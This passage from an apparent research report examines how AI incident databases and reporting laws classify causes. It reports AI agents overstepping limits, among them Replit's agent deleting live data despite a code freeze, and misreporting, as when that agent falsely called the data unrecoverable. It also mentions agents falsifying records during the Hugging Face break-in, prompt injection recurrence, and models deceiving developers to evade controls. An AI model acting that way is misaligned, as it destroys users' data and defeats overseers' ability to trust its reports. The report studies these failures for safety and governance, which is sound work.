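Removing the hazard shows that it matters but not why the agent ran into it. The team therefore took the 7 to 11 replications that each model had repeated most often and changed one thing at a time. Without any change, the models did harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. Adding a note after each tool output that stated the hazard and its consequence (in the Replit case, that the tests would delete the live data) cut this to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 62% or less for the others. A note of the same length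 about something else left harm at 83% to 98%, so the reduction came from the warning's content. Repeating the user's rule helped much less, leaving harm at 67% to 80%.

The team also went back to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and had the same model choose again, five times with no change and five times after each of several small edits. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. The most common reasons were that the task had asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53). In 42 sessions, mostly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent saw the hazard and went ahead anyway.

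In 62 of the 118 sessions, two or more different edits each halved the harm, so those sessions have no single root cause. Tang and colleagues' coders met the same problem in the pagination case but could not check whether both remedies would have worked.

### What a successful rebuild proves

A supported replication is good evidence that, in the rebuilt situation, the hazard is enough to make at least one tested model do the reported harm more often. Coding news reports cannot provide this evidence. A replication does not prove that the hazard caused the original incident, which involved a different model and a history that the builders had to guess. The result can also change with later models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the team tested later on 63 of the replications, did harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same set.

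The experiment also cannot distinguish a process failure from a capability gap. In a rebuild of either version of the warehouse accident, the robot would hit the worker only when she wore the reflective coat. The formula compares a world with the hazard to one without it and has no term for what people knew when they set things up.

Tests of precautions come a little closer. For 62 of the replications, the team added safeguards taken from the incident's report or the vendor's later fix, such as separate credentials for live systems. With these safeguards, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in only 3 of 237 sessions, and the other four models caused harm in 4% to 7%. When a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions, no model caused harm, but that user approved only what the task required, and a busy employee might approve more. These results show that a remedy works in the rebuilt incident,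 but like the fixes that Popchanovska and colleagues collected, they do not show that it was available before the original incident.

Dated documents can show whether a remedy was already known. Wang and colleagues recommend least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, and cite a 1975 paper for it. The principle was fifty years old when Replit's agent deleted the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that staff had begun rolling out separate databases the same weekend, "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Replit's current documentation describes an agent that reads live data only through a read-only copy. Like the warehouse's speed limiter, a fix that arrives within days was probably available before the harm.

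## Can these codings separate capability gaps from process failures?

The conclusion that Replit could have prevented the deletion comes from a company's own account, press reports and a 1975 paper. It could not be drawn from the codes that any scheme would give the incident. None of the causal codings records enough to separate capability gaps from process failures, though a few have fields that come close. Their published figures can also be used to work out how wide the uncertainty is.

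### Three facts about each incident

To sort an incident, a coder has to know three things:

1. the remedy, meaning what would have prevented the harm
2. its availability, meaning whether people knew of the remedy at the time and could have used it
3. its use, meaning whether somebody applied it properly

In these terms, an incident is a process failure if a remedy was available but nobody applied it properly, and a capability gap if no remedy was available. If somebody applied a measure properly and the harm still happened, that measure was not the remedy, and the coder has to look for a different one.

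The test is easy to apply when all three facts are public. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a study of AI products that do not work, describes a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that Nest Labs recalled in 2014. Users could silence the alarm by waving, and the company found in testing that it sometimes switched off by accident. This was a performance limit, because no sensor recognises a wave perfectly. But an ordinary engineering failsafe that kept the carbon monoxide alarm on would have removed the danger, so any injury from a silenced alarm would have been a process failure.

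Availability is usually the hardest fact to establish, partly because a task can be impossible for one set of developers and possible for another. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* gives the example of medical AI in the United States, where patients' records are often fragmented and wrong.

When Wang and colleagues made a simulated user confirm the agent's actions, the harm stopped, but GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks. Without any safeguard, it finished 94 of 234 tasks in a larger set. A coder would also have to decide whether a remedy counts as usable if it may reduce the finished work by a third.

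### The two schemes that come closest

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* sorted 283 AIAAIC cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology's failure caused harm. Two of its categories resemble the distinction between capability gaps and process failures. One, "missing safety features," covers failures that developers could foresee but not fully prevent, where an extra safeguard would have stopped the harm. It includes fatal crashes of Uber and Tesla cars, which US investigators blamed on the lack of measures such as remote driver monitoring. A coder who uses this category has to name the missing safeguard but doesn't have to establish when people first knew of it.

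Most examples in the "impossible tasks" category are not capability gaps, though the name suggests they are. One is software sold as able to infer criminality from a person's face. Nobody can make such a system work, but researchers had already discredited the idea. Selling it is closer to a process failure because a developer who checked the literature would have known it couldn't work.

The study also excluded "meta" failures, in which the surrounding infrastructure or environment caused harm through the system. These may include some of the lapses most relevant to this question.

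*The Agent Incident Registry* has 487 records covering publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026, mostly involving AI agents, each with a supporting quotation. Its team works for a company that sells security products for agents, which the paper declares as a conflict of interest. Each record has fields for the safeguards mentioned in the source, whether something bypassed them, and what the company involved did afterwards. If the source lacks this information, the coder enters "unknown", which does not count as evidence that no safeguard existed.

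For 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources lack information on how the safeguards performed, so the registry's team left these fields out of its statistics. Even if the fields were complete, they would cover only safeguards that were in place, and a process failure often involves a missing safeguard.

Here is how the schemes compare on the three facts:

| Scheme | Remedy | Availability | Use |
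|---|---|---|---|
| MIT entity, intent and timing | No field | No field | No field |
| CSET, first edition | No field | No field | "Assurance" implies inadequate control, whether or not better control existed |
| CSET, second edition | No field | No field | No field |
| Hoffmann's six mechanisms | Human review, for oversight failures only | No field | Shows that reviewers missed or accepted an error |
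| Goals, Methods and Failures | Sometimes implied, as by "Limited Dataset" | No field | No field |
| Li and colleagues | Checking the output, for improper use only | No field | Yes, for improper use |
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | A rule, for noncompliance only | The rule existed | The company broke it |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Human approval only | No field | Yes, for human approval |
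| Wang and colleagues | Tested in 62 replications | No field | Implied by "unchecked authority" |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | Later fix, if the source mentions one | No field | Only for safeguards in place |
| *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* | Implied by "missing safety features" | Partly, through "impossible tasks" | Implied by "missing safety features" |

The availability column is nearly empty. Its best entry is for broken rules, because a written rule proves that somebody had thought of the precaution, even if breaking the rule did not cause the harm.

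Turri and Dzombak (2022) had already described this weakness in *Why We Need to Know More*, which compared three early databases and warned that their categories relied too heavily on observable characteristics, making underlying factors hard to identify. The fields they list under the cause of harm include the probable level of intent, the type of harm and whether a harm nearly happened, none of which would help a coder identify a remedy.

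No published study of AI incidents appears to have asked coders directly whether a known practice would have prevented each harm. Such a study would be feasible for incidents with an official investigation or a detailed post-mortem. For other incidents, coders would mostly have to answer "unknown".

### The Replit deletion under each scheme

The Replit incident is a good test because it is unusually well documented and two accounts of it are true. The model did not recognise that its commands would destroy live data, and ran them despite an instruction to change nothing. The company also let an unreliable agent work on the same database that its customer's live app used.

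The author assigned the codes in this table using each scheme's published definitions, except for "semi-autonomous" and "realized harm", which are the Agent Incident Registry's own codes.

| Scheme | Code for the deletion | Account that the code fits |
|---|---|---|
| MIT variables and domains | AI, unintentional, post-deployment; lack of capability or robustness | Both |
| CSET, first edition | Specification and assurance | Both |
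| CSET, second edition | Tangible harm event with a clear link to the technology | Both |
| Hoffmann's six mechanisms | AI failure, perhaps also failure of human oversight | Both |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Unsafe Exposure or Access (known); Generalization Failure (potential) | One label for each account |
| Li and colleagues | Failure of commonsense reasoning; hallucination, for the false statements afterwards | Model |
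| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, if it covered adults | General robustness or reliability failure | Model |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Harm from the system's own behaviour, in intended use, without prior approval | Both |
| Wang and colleagues | Instruction disregard, or possibly wrong target | Model, though the rebuilt hazard fits the company |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | Semi-autonomous; realized harm; safety failure; code freeze in place but bypassed | Both |
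| *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* | Missing safety features | Company |

Some of these codes are debatable. Since Lemkin got the data back, an annotator using CSET's second edition might classify the incident as a near miss rather than a harm event. Fortune describes the code freeze as a protective measure, so a coder would probably list it in the registry's guardrail field as a safeguard that the agent bypassed. Readers of that entry might think the agent broke through a barrier, but on Replit the freeze was only an instruction, with nothing to enforce it.

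Most of the codes, including all of the MIT codes, would be the same if Replit had kept its databases separate and the agent had found some unforeseeable way around the separation. The OECD's machine-written summary accurately describes the incident as raising concerns about both reliability and safeguards, but it does not separate the two either.

The codes that favour one account do so mainly because of a rule or a category list. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* codes incidents by the mechanism closest to the harm, which for a deletion is the agent that ran the command. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* has a category for absent safeguards, which covers the company's omission.

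### Incidents with both kinds of cause

By definition, an incident as a whole cannot be both a capability gap and a process failure, since a known practice either would have prevented it or would not. Its causes can be of both kinds, though. The three facts therefore work better when a coder asks about each contributing cause. For Replit, using what the company, SaaStr and the press have published, the answers might look like this (again, the author's own coding):

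| Contributing cause | Remedy | Available in July 2025? | Used? | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | A model that always follows instructions | Probably not | – | Capability gap |
| Development and the live app shared a database | Separate databases | Yes | No | Process failure |
| Nothing enforced the code freeze | Blocking or confirming destructive commands | Very probably | No | Process failure |
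| The agent said the data was unrecoverable | Giving the agent the documentation on backups | Yes | No | Process failure, though it only made the aftermath worse |

The deletion as a whole was a process failure, because separate databases would have prevented it. But that label alone would leave out the agent's failure to follow a rule, which still needed research. An agent that ignores a rule about databases may also ignore one about payments or patient records, where separating systems may not help. Calling the deletion a "capability gap" would be worse, because it would suggest that Replit could only wait for better models.

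The break-in at Hugging Face also combined unsolved problems of model behaviour with lapses in isolation that OpenAI could have avoided. Many of the harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined had several causes too. Some causes concerned the model's information and others concerned the task or its surroundings, so choosing a single label for such a session would be arbitrary.

Two studies can label the same event differently without either being wrong. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* classifies the British English-test scandal as a design failure, because the software seemed built more to catch cheats than to protect the falsely accused. Hoffmann uses it as her main example of failed human oversight. It was a process failure under either label, because a less accusatory design and a check on the overall rate of accusations were both feasible. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* also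 places an Idaho benefits algorithm in two of its own categories, because the developers trained it on unsound data and the officials who heard appeals felt unqualified to question its results.

Giving each incident a single label can greatly distort the totals. Suppose that, of 100 incidents, 10 have only a capability gap, 30 have only a process failure, and 60 have both. A known practice would have prevented 90 of the 100. If coders must choose the cause closest to the harm, and in the 60 mixed cases this is always the model's behaviour, they will report 70 capability gaps and 30 process failures. A government that relied on these figures would spend too much on research and too little on inspection.

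The obvious improvement is to allow several labels, as both Hoffmann and Li and colleagues do. A fault tree, a diagram showing which conditions had to combine to produce a failure, would preserve more detail. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Mylius has tried this, using language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. The trees still depend on what the reports contain.

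### How far the published counts can narrow the answer

Hoffmann linked 89 of her 200 sampled incidents to AI failure but recorded nothing that divides them further. The number of process failures among them could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 89, or 0% to 44.5% of the whole sample, and the same is true of capability gaps. The other 111 incidents do not narrow this range, since misuse and failed oversight can also involve skipped precautions.

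The true number is almost certainly between the two extremes. Cases like the Arkansas care-hours software make it hard to believe that none of the 89 were process failures. But that is a judgement from individual cases, and the coding itself gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 20 over one of 70.

Statisticians call such limits identification bounds. A larger sample does not narrow them, as it would a confidence interval, because they come from missing information rather than chance. If someone coded 1,600 incidents the same way and again found AI failure in 44.5% of them, or 712, anywhere from 0 to all 712 could be process failures.

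The way to narrow the range is to settle individual cases:

lowest possible number = incidents shown to be process failures

highest possible number = all incidents − incidents shown to be capability gaps

Suppose court records and investigations showed that 20 of the 89 were process failures and 5 were capability gaps. The other 64 would still be unknown, so the number of process failures could be anywhere from 20 to 84. Counting only the 25 settled cases would put the share of process failures at 80%, though the share among all 89 could be as low as 22%.

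The settled cases would probably also make process failures look more common than capability gaps, even if the two were equally common. An investigator can prove a process failure by finding one known practice that would have worked, but proving a capability gap means ruling out every plausible practice. Capability gaps will therefore tend to stay among the unknown cases.

Bounds can be useful when coders are sure about most records. *The Agent Incident Registry* reports that 124 of the 380 records in which an agent acted (33%) involved realized harm. Its coders had doubts about who or what had acted in 113 of the catalogue's records, a minority. Reassigning all of these to lower or raise the share as much as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%. No coding of AI incidents has yet produced similarly useful bounds for process failures.

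### Correcting for coders' mistakes

Now suppose that a study did label every incident as either a process failure or something else, and found 60% process failures. The coders would make mistakes, and two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of true process failures that coders label as such. Specificity is the share of other incidents that they correctly label as something else. The observed share mixes correct labels with false ones:

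observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 and coders label 60% of incidents as process failures, the true share is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 67%. If they label 30%, the true share is (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 17%. Of 90 incidents in the second case, 15 would be real process failures, and coders would find 12 of them. They would also mislabel 15 of the other 75, so more than half of their 27 process-failure labels would be wrong.

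The result depends heavily on which kind of mistake is more common:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if 60% observed | True share if 30% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 63% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 40% | Impossible |

A coder who works from news reports might resemble the third row, missing many process failures because the skipped tests never became public. A coder influenced by hindsight might resemble the last row, labeling 40% of the incidents that were not process failures as process failures. With that coder, an observed share of 30% could arise only by chance. If a coder's error rates could fall anywhere between these two cases, an observed share of 60% is compatible with a true share anywhere from 40% to 100%.

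The correction also magnifies chance variation. If the 60% came from a sample of 200 incidents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 67% before correction, and from about 55% to 78% after correction with both rates at 0.8.

Nobody has measured these two rates for process failures, because that would require a set of incidents whose correct labels are already known. The set would have to be fairly large, because if coders labelled 40 of 50 established process failures correctly, their true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

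Agreement between coders cannot replace such a test. If half of all incidents were process failures, and two coders each had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 and made their mistakes independently, their kappa would be only 0.36. Under the same assumptions, a kappa of 0.67 would imply that both rates were about 0.91. But coders who read the same article do not make independent mistakes, so their kappa could be high even if their sensitivity was low.

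### What malicious use and recurrence reveal

The best defence of the existing codings is that they were built for other purposes and serve some of them well, such as separating deliberate harm from accidents and identifying repeated failures.

Separating deliberate harm from accidents can reveal gaps in security testing. *The Agent Incident Registry* contains 92 failures with no adversary, 87 of which caused real harm. The paper compares these with InjecAgent, a widely used security test for agents, and finds that all 1,054 of InjecAgent's basic test cases involve an attacker's planted instructions. An agent could pass every one and still delete a live database. This finding depends only on how the harm began, so missing information about remedies does not weaken it. Most of the real-world incidents that Wang and colleagues collected also had no attacker.

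Intent does not settle whether anyone could have prevented the harm, however, because some malicious uses have an available remedy and others do not. Hoffmann suggests that bans can work against systems whose only purpose is unacceptable, such as apps that make fake nude images. General-purpose models are harder to deal with, because a safeguard that stops one from writing malware may also make it worse at writing ordinary programs. She argues that a system nobody could misuse would often be barely useful.

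Recurrence seems more promising as evidence. If a failure happens again after it becomes public, somebody may have ignored the lesson. The AI Incident Database makes such patterns easier to find. For example, an editor's note on its Replit record points to a similar incident in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files.

A failure is likely to recur whether people ignore a known remedy or nobody knows how to stop it, so recurrence alone barely helps to tell the two apart. The repeated wrongful arrests that Hoffmann attributes to faulty facial recognition look like a case of an ignored remedy. Police could have prevented them by finding independent evidence before an arrest, which was standard practice long before facial recognition. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* cites documents showing that police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photos in almost half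 of one year's facial recognition searches.

Prompt injection also recurs constantly, but for much of the period there has been no complete remedy, because defences often fail against similar attacks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, tracking where an agent's data came from prevented all harm from the original attacks, but modified attacks still succeeded against two of the five models. Some of these incidents were preventable, but probably not all of them.

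In both examples, the number of repetitions is of little help, but evidence about the remedy is useful. Repetition can also mislead readers about whether two failures are the same. Separate databases would have saved SaaStr's records but not the files on a Gemini CLI user's computer, though a confirmation step might have helped in both cases.

Recurrence does show that companies had notice of the danger. Once Replit's deletion had made the news, other companies could no longer claim that such a deletion was unforeseeable. This makes hindsight bias less of a worry for later incidents, but a company can know about a danger without knowing how to prevent it.

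Better evidence would come from comparing companies that adopted a remedy with companies that did not. The cause would be neglect if deletions continued only where agents could still reach live databases, and an inadequate remedy if they were just as common where companies had separated the databases. This comparison requires the number of agents running under each arrangement, including those that never caused trouble. *The Agent Incident Registry* has no such figures and notes that public sources seldom report safeguards that worked.

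## What incident records leave out and what reporting rules ask for

Incident records mostly lack the facts needed to compare companies that took a precaution with companies that did not. News coverage seldom reveals which version of a model was running, how its developers had tested it, who had already warned of the problem, which safeguards were in place, or who decided to go ahead. New laws in the European Union, California and New York require companies to report some of these facts to the authorities. But the laws cover few kinds of incident, and the authorities do not have to publish the individual reports.

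### Facts that the records lack

In 2022, Turri and Dzombak compared the fields of the AIID, AIAAIC and Where in the World is AI?, an interactive map. Only the AIID had a field for the data a system used, and none of the three had a field for tests, earlier warnings or safeguards. They traced part of the difficulty of recording AI incidents to AI itself. An aviation fault usually lies in a physical part that many aircraft share, while AI failures tend to depend on the particular system and setting. Developers also keep changing their systems, so an AI record needs a longer and more detailed timeline than a crash record.

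Aviation also has official investigators. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that AI incident databases have nothing comparable and depend mainly on trade and news media. They cite critics who say such reports contain too little information for developers to avoid repeating mistakes. In July 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* still found no standard requirements for what companies should monitor and report.

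Records often name a product without the exact model behind it, even though models behind the same product can behave very differently. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's published figures on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It estimates that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired answers in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, but in only 8% from October. A coder who knows only that an incident involved "ChatGPT" cannot tell which of these models was running. Ezell and colleagues want every report to name the exact model and system version, so that investigators can group related incidents. Outsiders may struggle to identify the model at all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compared the published policies of eleven AI developers, and only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's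 explicitly mention ways to trace a model's use or output downstream, such as watermarks.

Incident archives contain little about tests done before release unless a court or regulator has made them public. Turri and Dzombak noted that public registers already described some AI systems in advance, but that no incident database linked to them. Such links would let readers compare what a developer had documented beforehand with what went wrong, but the documentation may be thin. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) found poor information about data practices across a wide range of AI systems that had caused public concern. A developer that does not describe its data is also unlikely to disclose which tests it skipped.

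Warnings that come before an incident usually stay inside the company. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the public learned of them only from the company's report in late August. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Aviation and other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

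*The Agent Incident Registry* found that information about safeguards is just as scarce. Wang and colleagues' corrections show that even the facts in a record need checking. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends that companies preserve the documents an investigator would need, including descriptions of safeguards, the assumptions behind risk assessments, and changes to operating procedures. These documents could show whether a procedure existed on the day of the incident and whether somebody had recently weakened it.

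The decision to deploy is probably the hardest part of an incident to reconstruct. The AIID records which organisation deployed a system, but not who approved it or what that person had been told. The public learned of Amazon's attitude to dismissing delivery drivers by software because an engineer spoke to a reporter. Only four of the eleven developers' policies explicitly mention internal escalation or whistle-blowing channels. Turri and Dzombak suggested learning from aviation, where a confidential system has collected over a million reports from pilots, mechanics and others. A similar system for AI would let developers describe a bad decision without fear for their reputations.

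Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to outsiders from facts that are unattainable to everyone. The fact that a company skipped a test is usually only unavailable, because someone at the company knows about it. The exact state of a chatbot that a customer had modified may be unattainable if nobody kept a copy. Reporting rules can get unavailable facts to the authorities, but they can keep facts from becoming unattainable only by making companies keep better records before anything goes wrong.

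### Why counts are not rates

Complete records would still not show how dangerous a system is. Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that a raw count mixes together:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the record

Incident counts don't measure exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. If recorded incidents double, people could be using the systems twice as much, the systems could have become twice as harmful, or journalists could be covering twice as many cases. Archives built from news reports also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harm.

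Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating exposure from harm. Their co-authors include Mylius, Slattery and McGregor, who worked on the collections and codings that the method draws on. An analyst first defines one type of incident using four components, abbreviated as SORT:

- **Subject**: who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity**: what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event**: the harm to count
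- **Timeframe**: the period in which to count it

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two successive periods, using direct measurements if they exist, combinations of partial sources if not, and expert judgement as a last resort. If experts cannot give a rough range, the analyst abstains. Otherwise the analyst uses the trends in exposure and harm per exposure to put the incident type in one of four classes. It is "escalating" if both are rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, and "concentrating" or "receding" if exposure is falling.

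Self-driving cars are the clearest worked case. US regulators recorded 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from Waymo's share of all self-driving miles. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. Using either one alone would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

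The evidence on chatbots and self-harm is weaker. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that chatbots encouraged these thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million and 4 million of those conversations. This implies that the rate of harmful conversations fell from 60% to 33%. But the team calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the total by OpenAI's shares of undesired answers. The rate is therefore just the average of those shares over each year, and the usage estimates add no independent evidence that chatbots became safer. OpenAI also measured the shares on especially challenging conversations with its own models, and the team applied them to every chatbot.

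The team left three of its five cases unclassified, including wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. AI Incident Database records suggest between 15 and 71 such arrests in 2024, but nobody systematically counts how often state and local police run facial recognition searches.

If companies published how many agents they run, researchers could use the same method for questions about precautions, such as whether coding agents delete live data less often at companies with separate databases.

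### Checking the language model against human raters

To find matching incidents, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each AIID record and judge whether it fitted the subject and the risk event. By default, the model saw only the record's title, description and named parties. Human raters then labelled a sample without seeing the model's answers, three of them for self-driving cars and four for chatbots. These are the average Cohen's kappas between pairs of raters:

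| Judgement | Self-driving cars: two humans | Self-driving cars: model and human | Chatbots: two humans | Chatbots: model and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject fits | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Risk event fits | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Both fit | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people on the combined judgement at least as well as people agreed with each other. It was much worse at recognising the risk event for self-driving cars, which is worrying because that judgement decides what counts as a harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check, since it covers two questions and a single run of one model. One pair of raters agreed perfectly on the chatbot records, possibly because the human had seen the model's labels. The team reports kappas only for whether a record matches the question, not for the model's estimates of how many people each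 incident harmed.

### One event or thousands

Those estimates matter because one record can cover a single harm or many. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching AIID records for chatbots and self-harm in 2025, which together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two records, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on a review of chatbot characters that promote harm. For investment scams using deepfakes, 21 records in 2025 covered between 23 and 970,166 victims.

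The OECD's monitor often has several entries for one event. It had 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left only three individual cases.

Counting people harmed instead of records can reverse a finding about causes. Suppose an archive has ten records. Nine describe capability gaps that harmed one person each, and the tenth describes a process failure that harmed 91. Process failures then make up 10% of the records but account for 91% of the people harmed. A regulator who wants to know how often companies neglect precautions would count records, while one who wants to reduce harm would count people.

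The AIID's editors have proposed filing repeated harms as "variants" of one incident if they involve the same system, similar harm and the same causes. This works well when the cause is known, as with a translation system that makes the same mistake for many users. It is harder to apply to crashes involving the same car model. Paeth and colleagues give the examples of a car that brakes unexpectedly on a highway and one that misreads a stop sign, and note that reports often lack the technical details needed to tell such accidents apart. An editor then has to guess the cause to decide whether a crash is a variant.

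### What the official forms ask about cause

Companies could supply many of the missing facts if official forms requested them. The European Commission has published two templates under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presents the one for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. The other covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the law calls models with systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates it to 4 November 2025. The OECD has proposed 29 criteria for a common international report, and CSET's Dixon and Frase have proposed components for a mandatory scheme. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares these approaches and adds a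 template of its own:

| Form | Questions about cause | Which safeguards existed? | Did people follow them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, high-risk systems | What went wrong and the likely cause, with root causes left to the final report | No question described | No question described |
| Commission, general-purpose models | Chain of events and root cause analysis | Only those that failed or that someone bypassed | Partly, through the same analysis |
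| OECD's 29 criteria | Direct cause or contributing factor; overreliance, misuse or human error; failures of data, model or system | No question described | No question described, though "human error" may hint at it |
| CSET's components | Detailed categories, plus technical documents and context | Yes, through records of existing safeguards and policies | No question described |
| Template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* | Suspected factors, including organisational context and policy gaps | Yes, but optional | No |

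The Commission's high-risk form starts with open questions, and companies are expected to update their answers. Open questions are sensible because causes often emerge late, but they also make it easy to leave things out. In the warehouse example, the robot's manufacturer could truthfully write that the camera software had failed to recognise a reflective coat, and the form would not prompt anyone to mention the skipped test.

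The form for general-purpose models is more demanding because it follows the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Ezell and colleagues criticised the Code's third draft for requiring a root cause analysis without explaining how to do one. The final Code, from July 2025, at least specifies that the analysis should cover any failure or circumvention of the developer's safeguards. The analysis could therefore reveal a safeguard that failed, but the developer could still omit any mention of one it never installed.

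The template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* usefully has reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Its safeguards field needs only one more question to record whether a remedy was used, namely whether staff had applied each measure at the time. It would need a second question, about measures the company knew of but had not adopted, to record whether a remedy was available.

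### Which incidents the laws cover

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
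| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
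| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same definition as California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Two of these laws changed in 2026. The European Commission had expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to the two dates in the table, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so companies will presumably have no incidents to report under it before those dates. New York replaced its original trigger, which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, with California's definition. The 72-hour deadline comes from the governor's announcement when she signed the act in December 2025.

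The triggers exclude most of the incidents in the public archives. None of these laws would have required anyone to report the Replit deletion, because a coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system and nobody was injured. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that, in financial services, the AI Act requires an additional report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

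It is harder to tell whether California's clause on deception covers the break-in at Hugging Face, because the clause excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation, but it tested their ability to exploit software flaws, not their willingness to falsify records. The clause might therefore apply, if the falsified records also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

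### Which gaps the rules would close

The EU rules should largely settle which system was involved in the incidents they cover. The form for high-risk systems identifies a product by its number in the EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software version. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their evaluation methods and results, so investigators who obtain these documents could check whether an obvious test is missing. California's reports will reveal less, because the law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of a model.

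Earlier warnings would still be hard to find. The Commission's high-risk form has separate fields for when an incident began and when someone detected it, so it would show a long delay in detection. But it has no obvious place for an alert that staff saw and dismissed before the incident began. The form for general-purpose models may capture such an alert, since a thorough chain of events would include it.

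As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes them, none of the forms has a question about who approved the deployment. The company that files the report may also not be the one that made the mistake. Article 73 puts the duty to report mainly on the provider. In the warehouse example, the provider is the robot's manufacturer, but the warehouse's manager skipped the test.

The rules would not produce incident rates. The AI Act separately requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to analyse the data. The EU's definition of a serious incident also excludes near misses, so reports will seldom describe a precaution that worked.

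Most of what the authorities learn will not reach the researchers who code incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, EU reports go to different bodies with no mandate to combine or publish them, and neither California nor New York requires public disclosure. California's emergency services office must produce an anonymised annual summary from 2027, but the summary may not contain enough detail to code incidents by cause.
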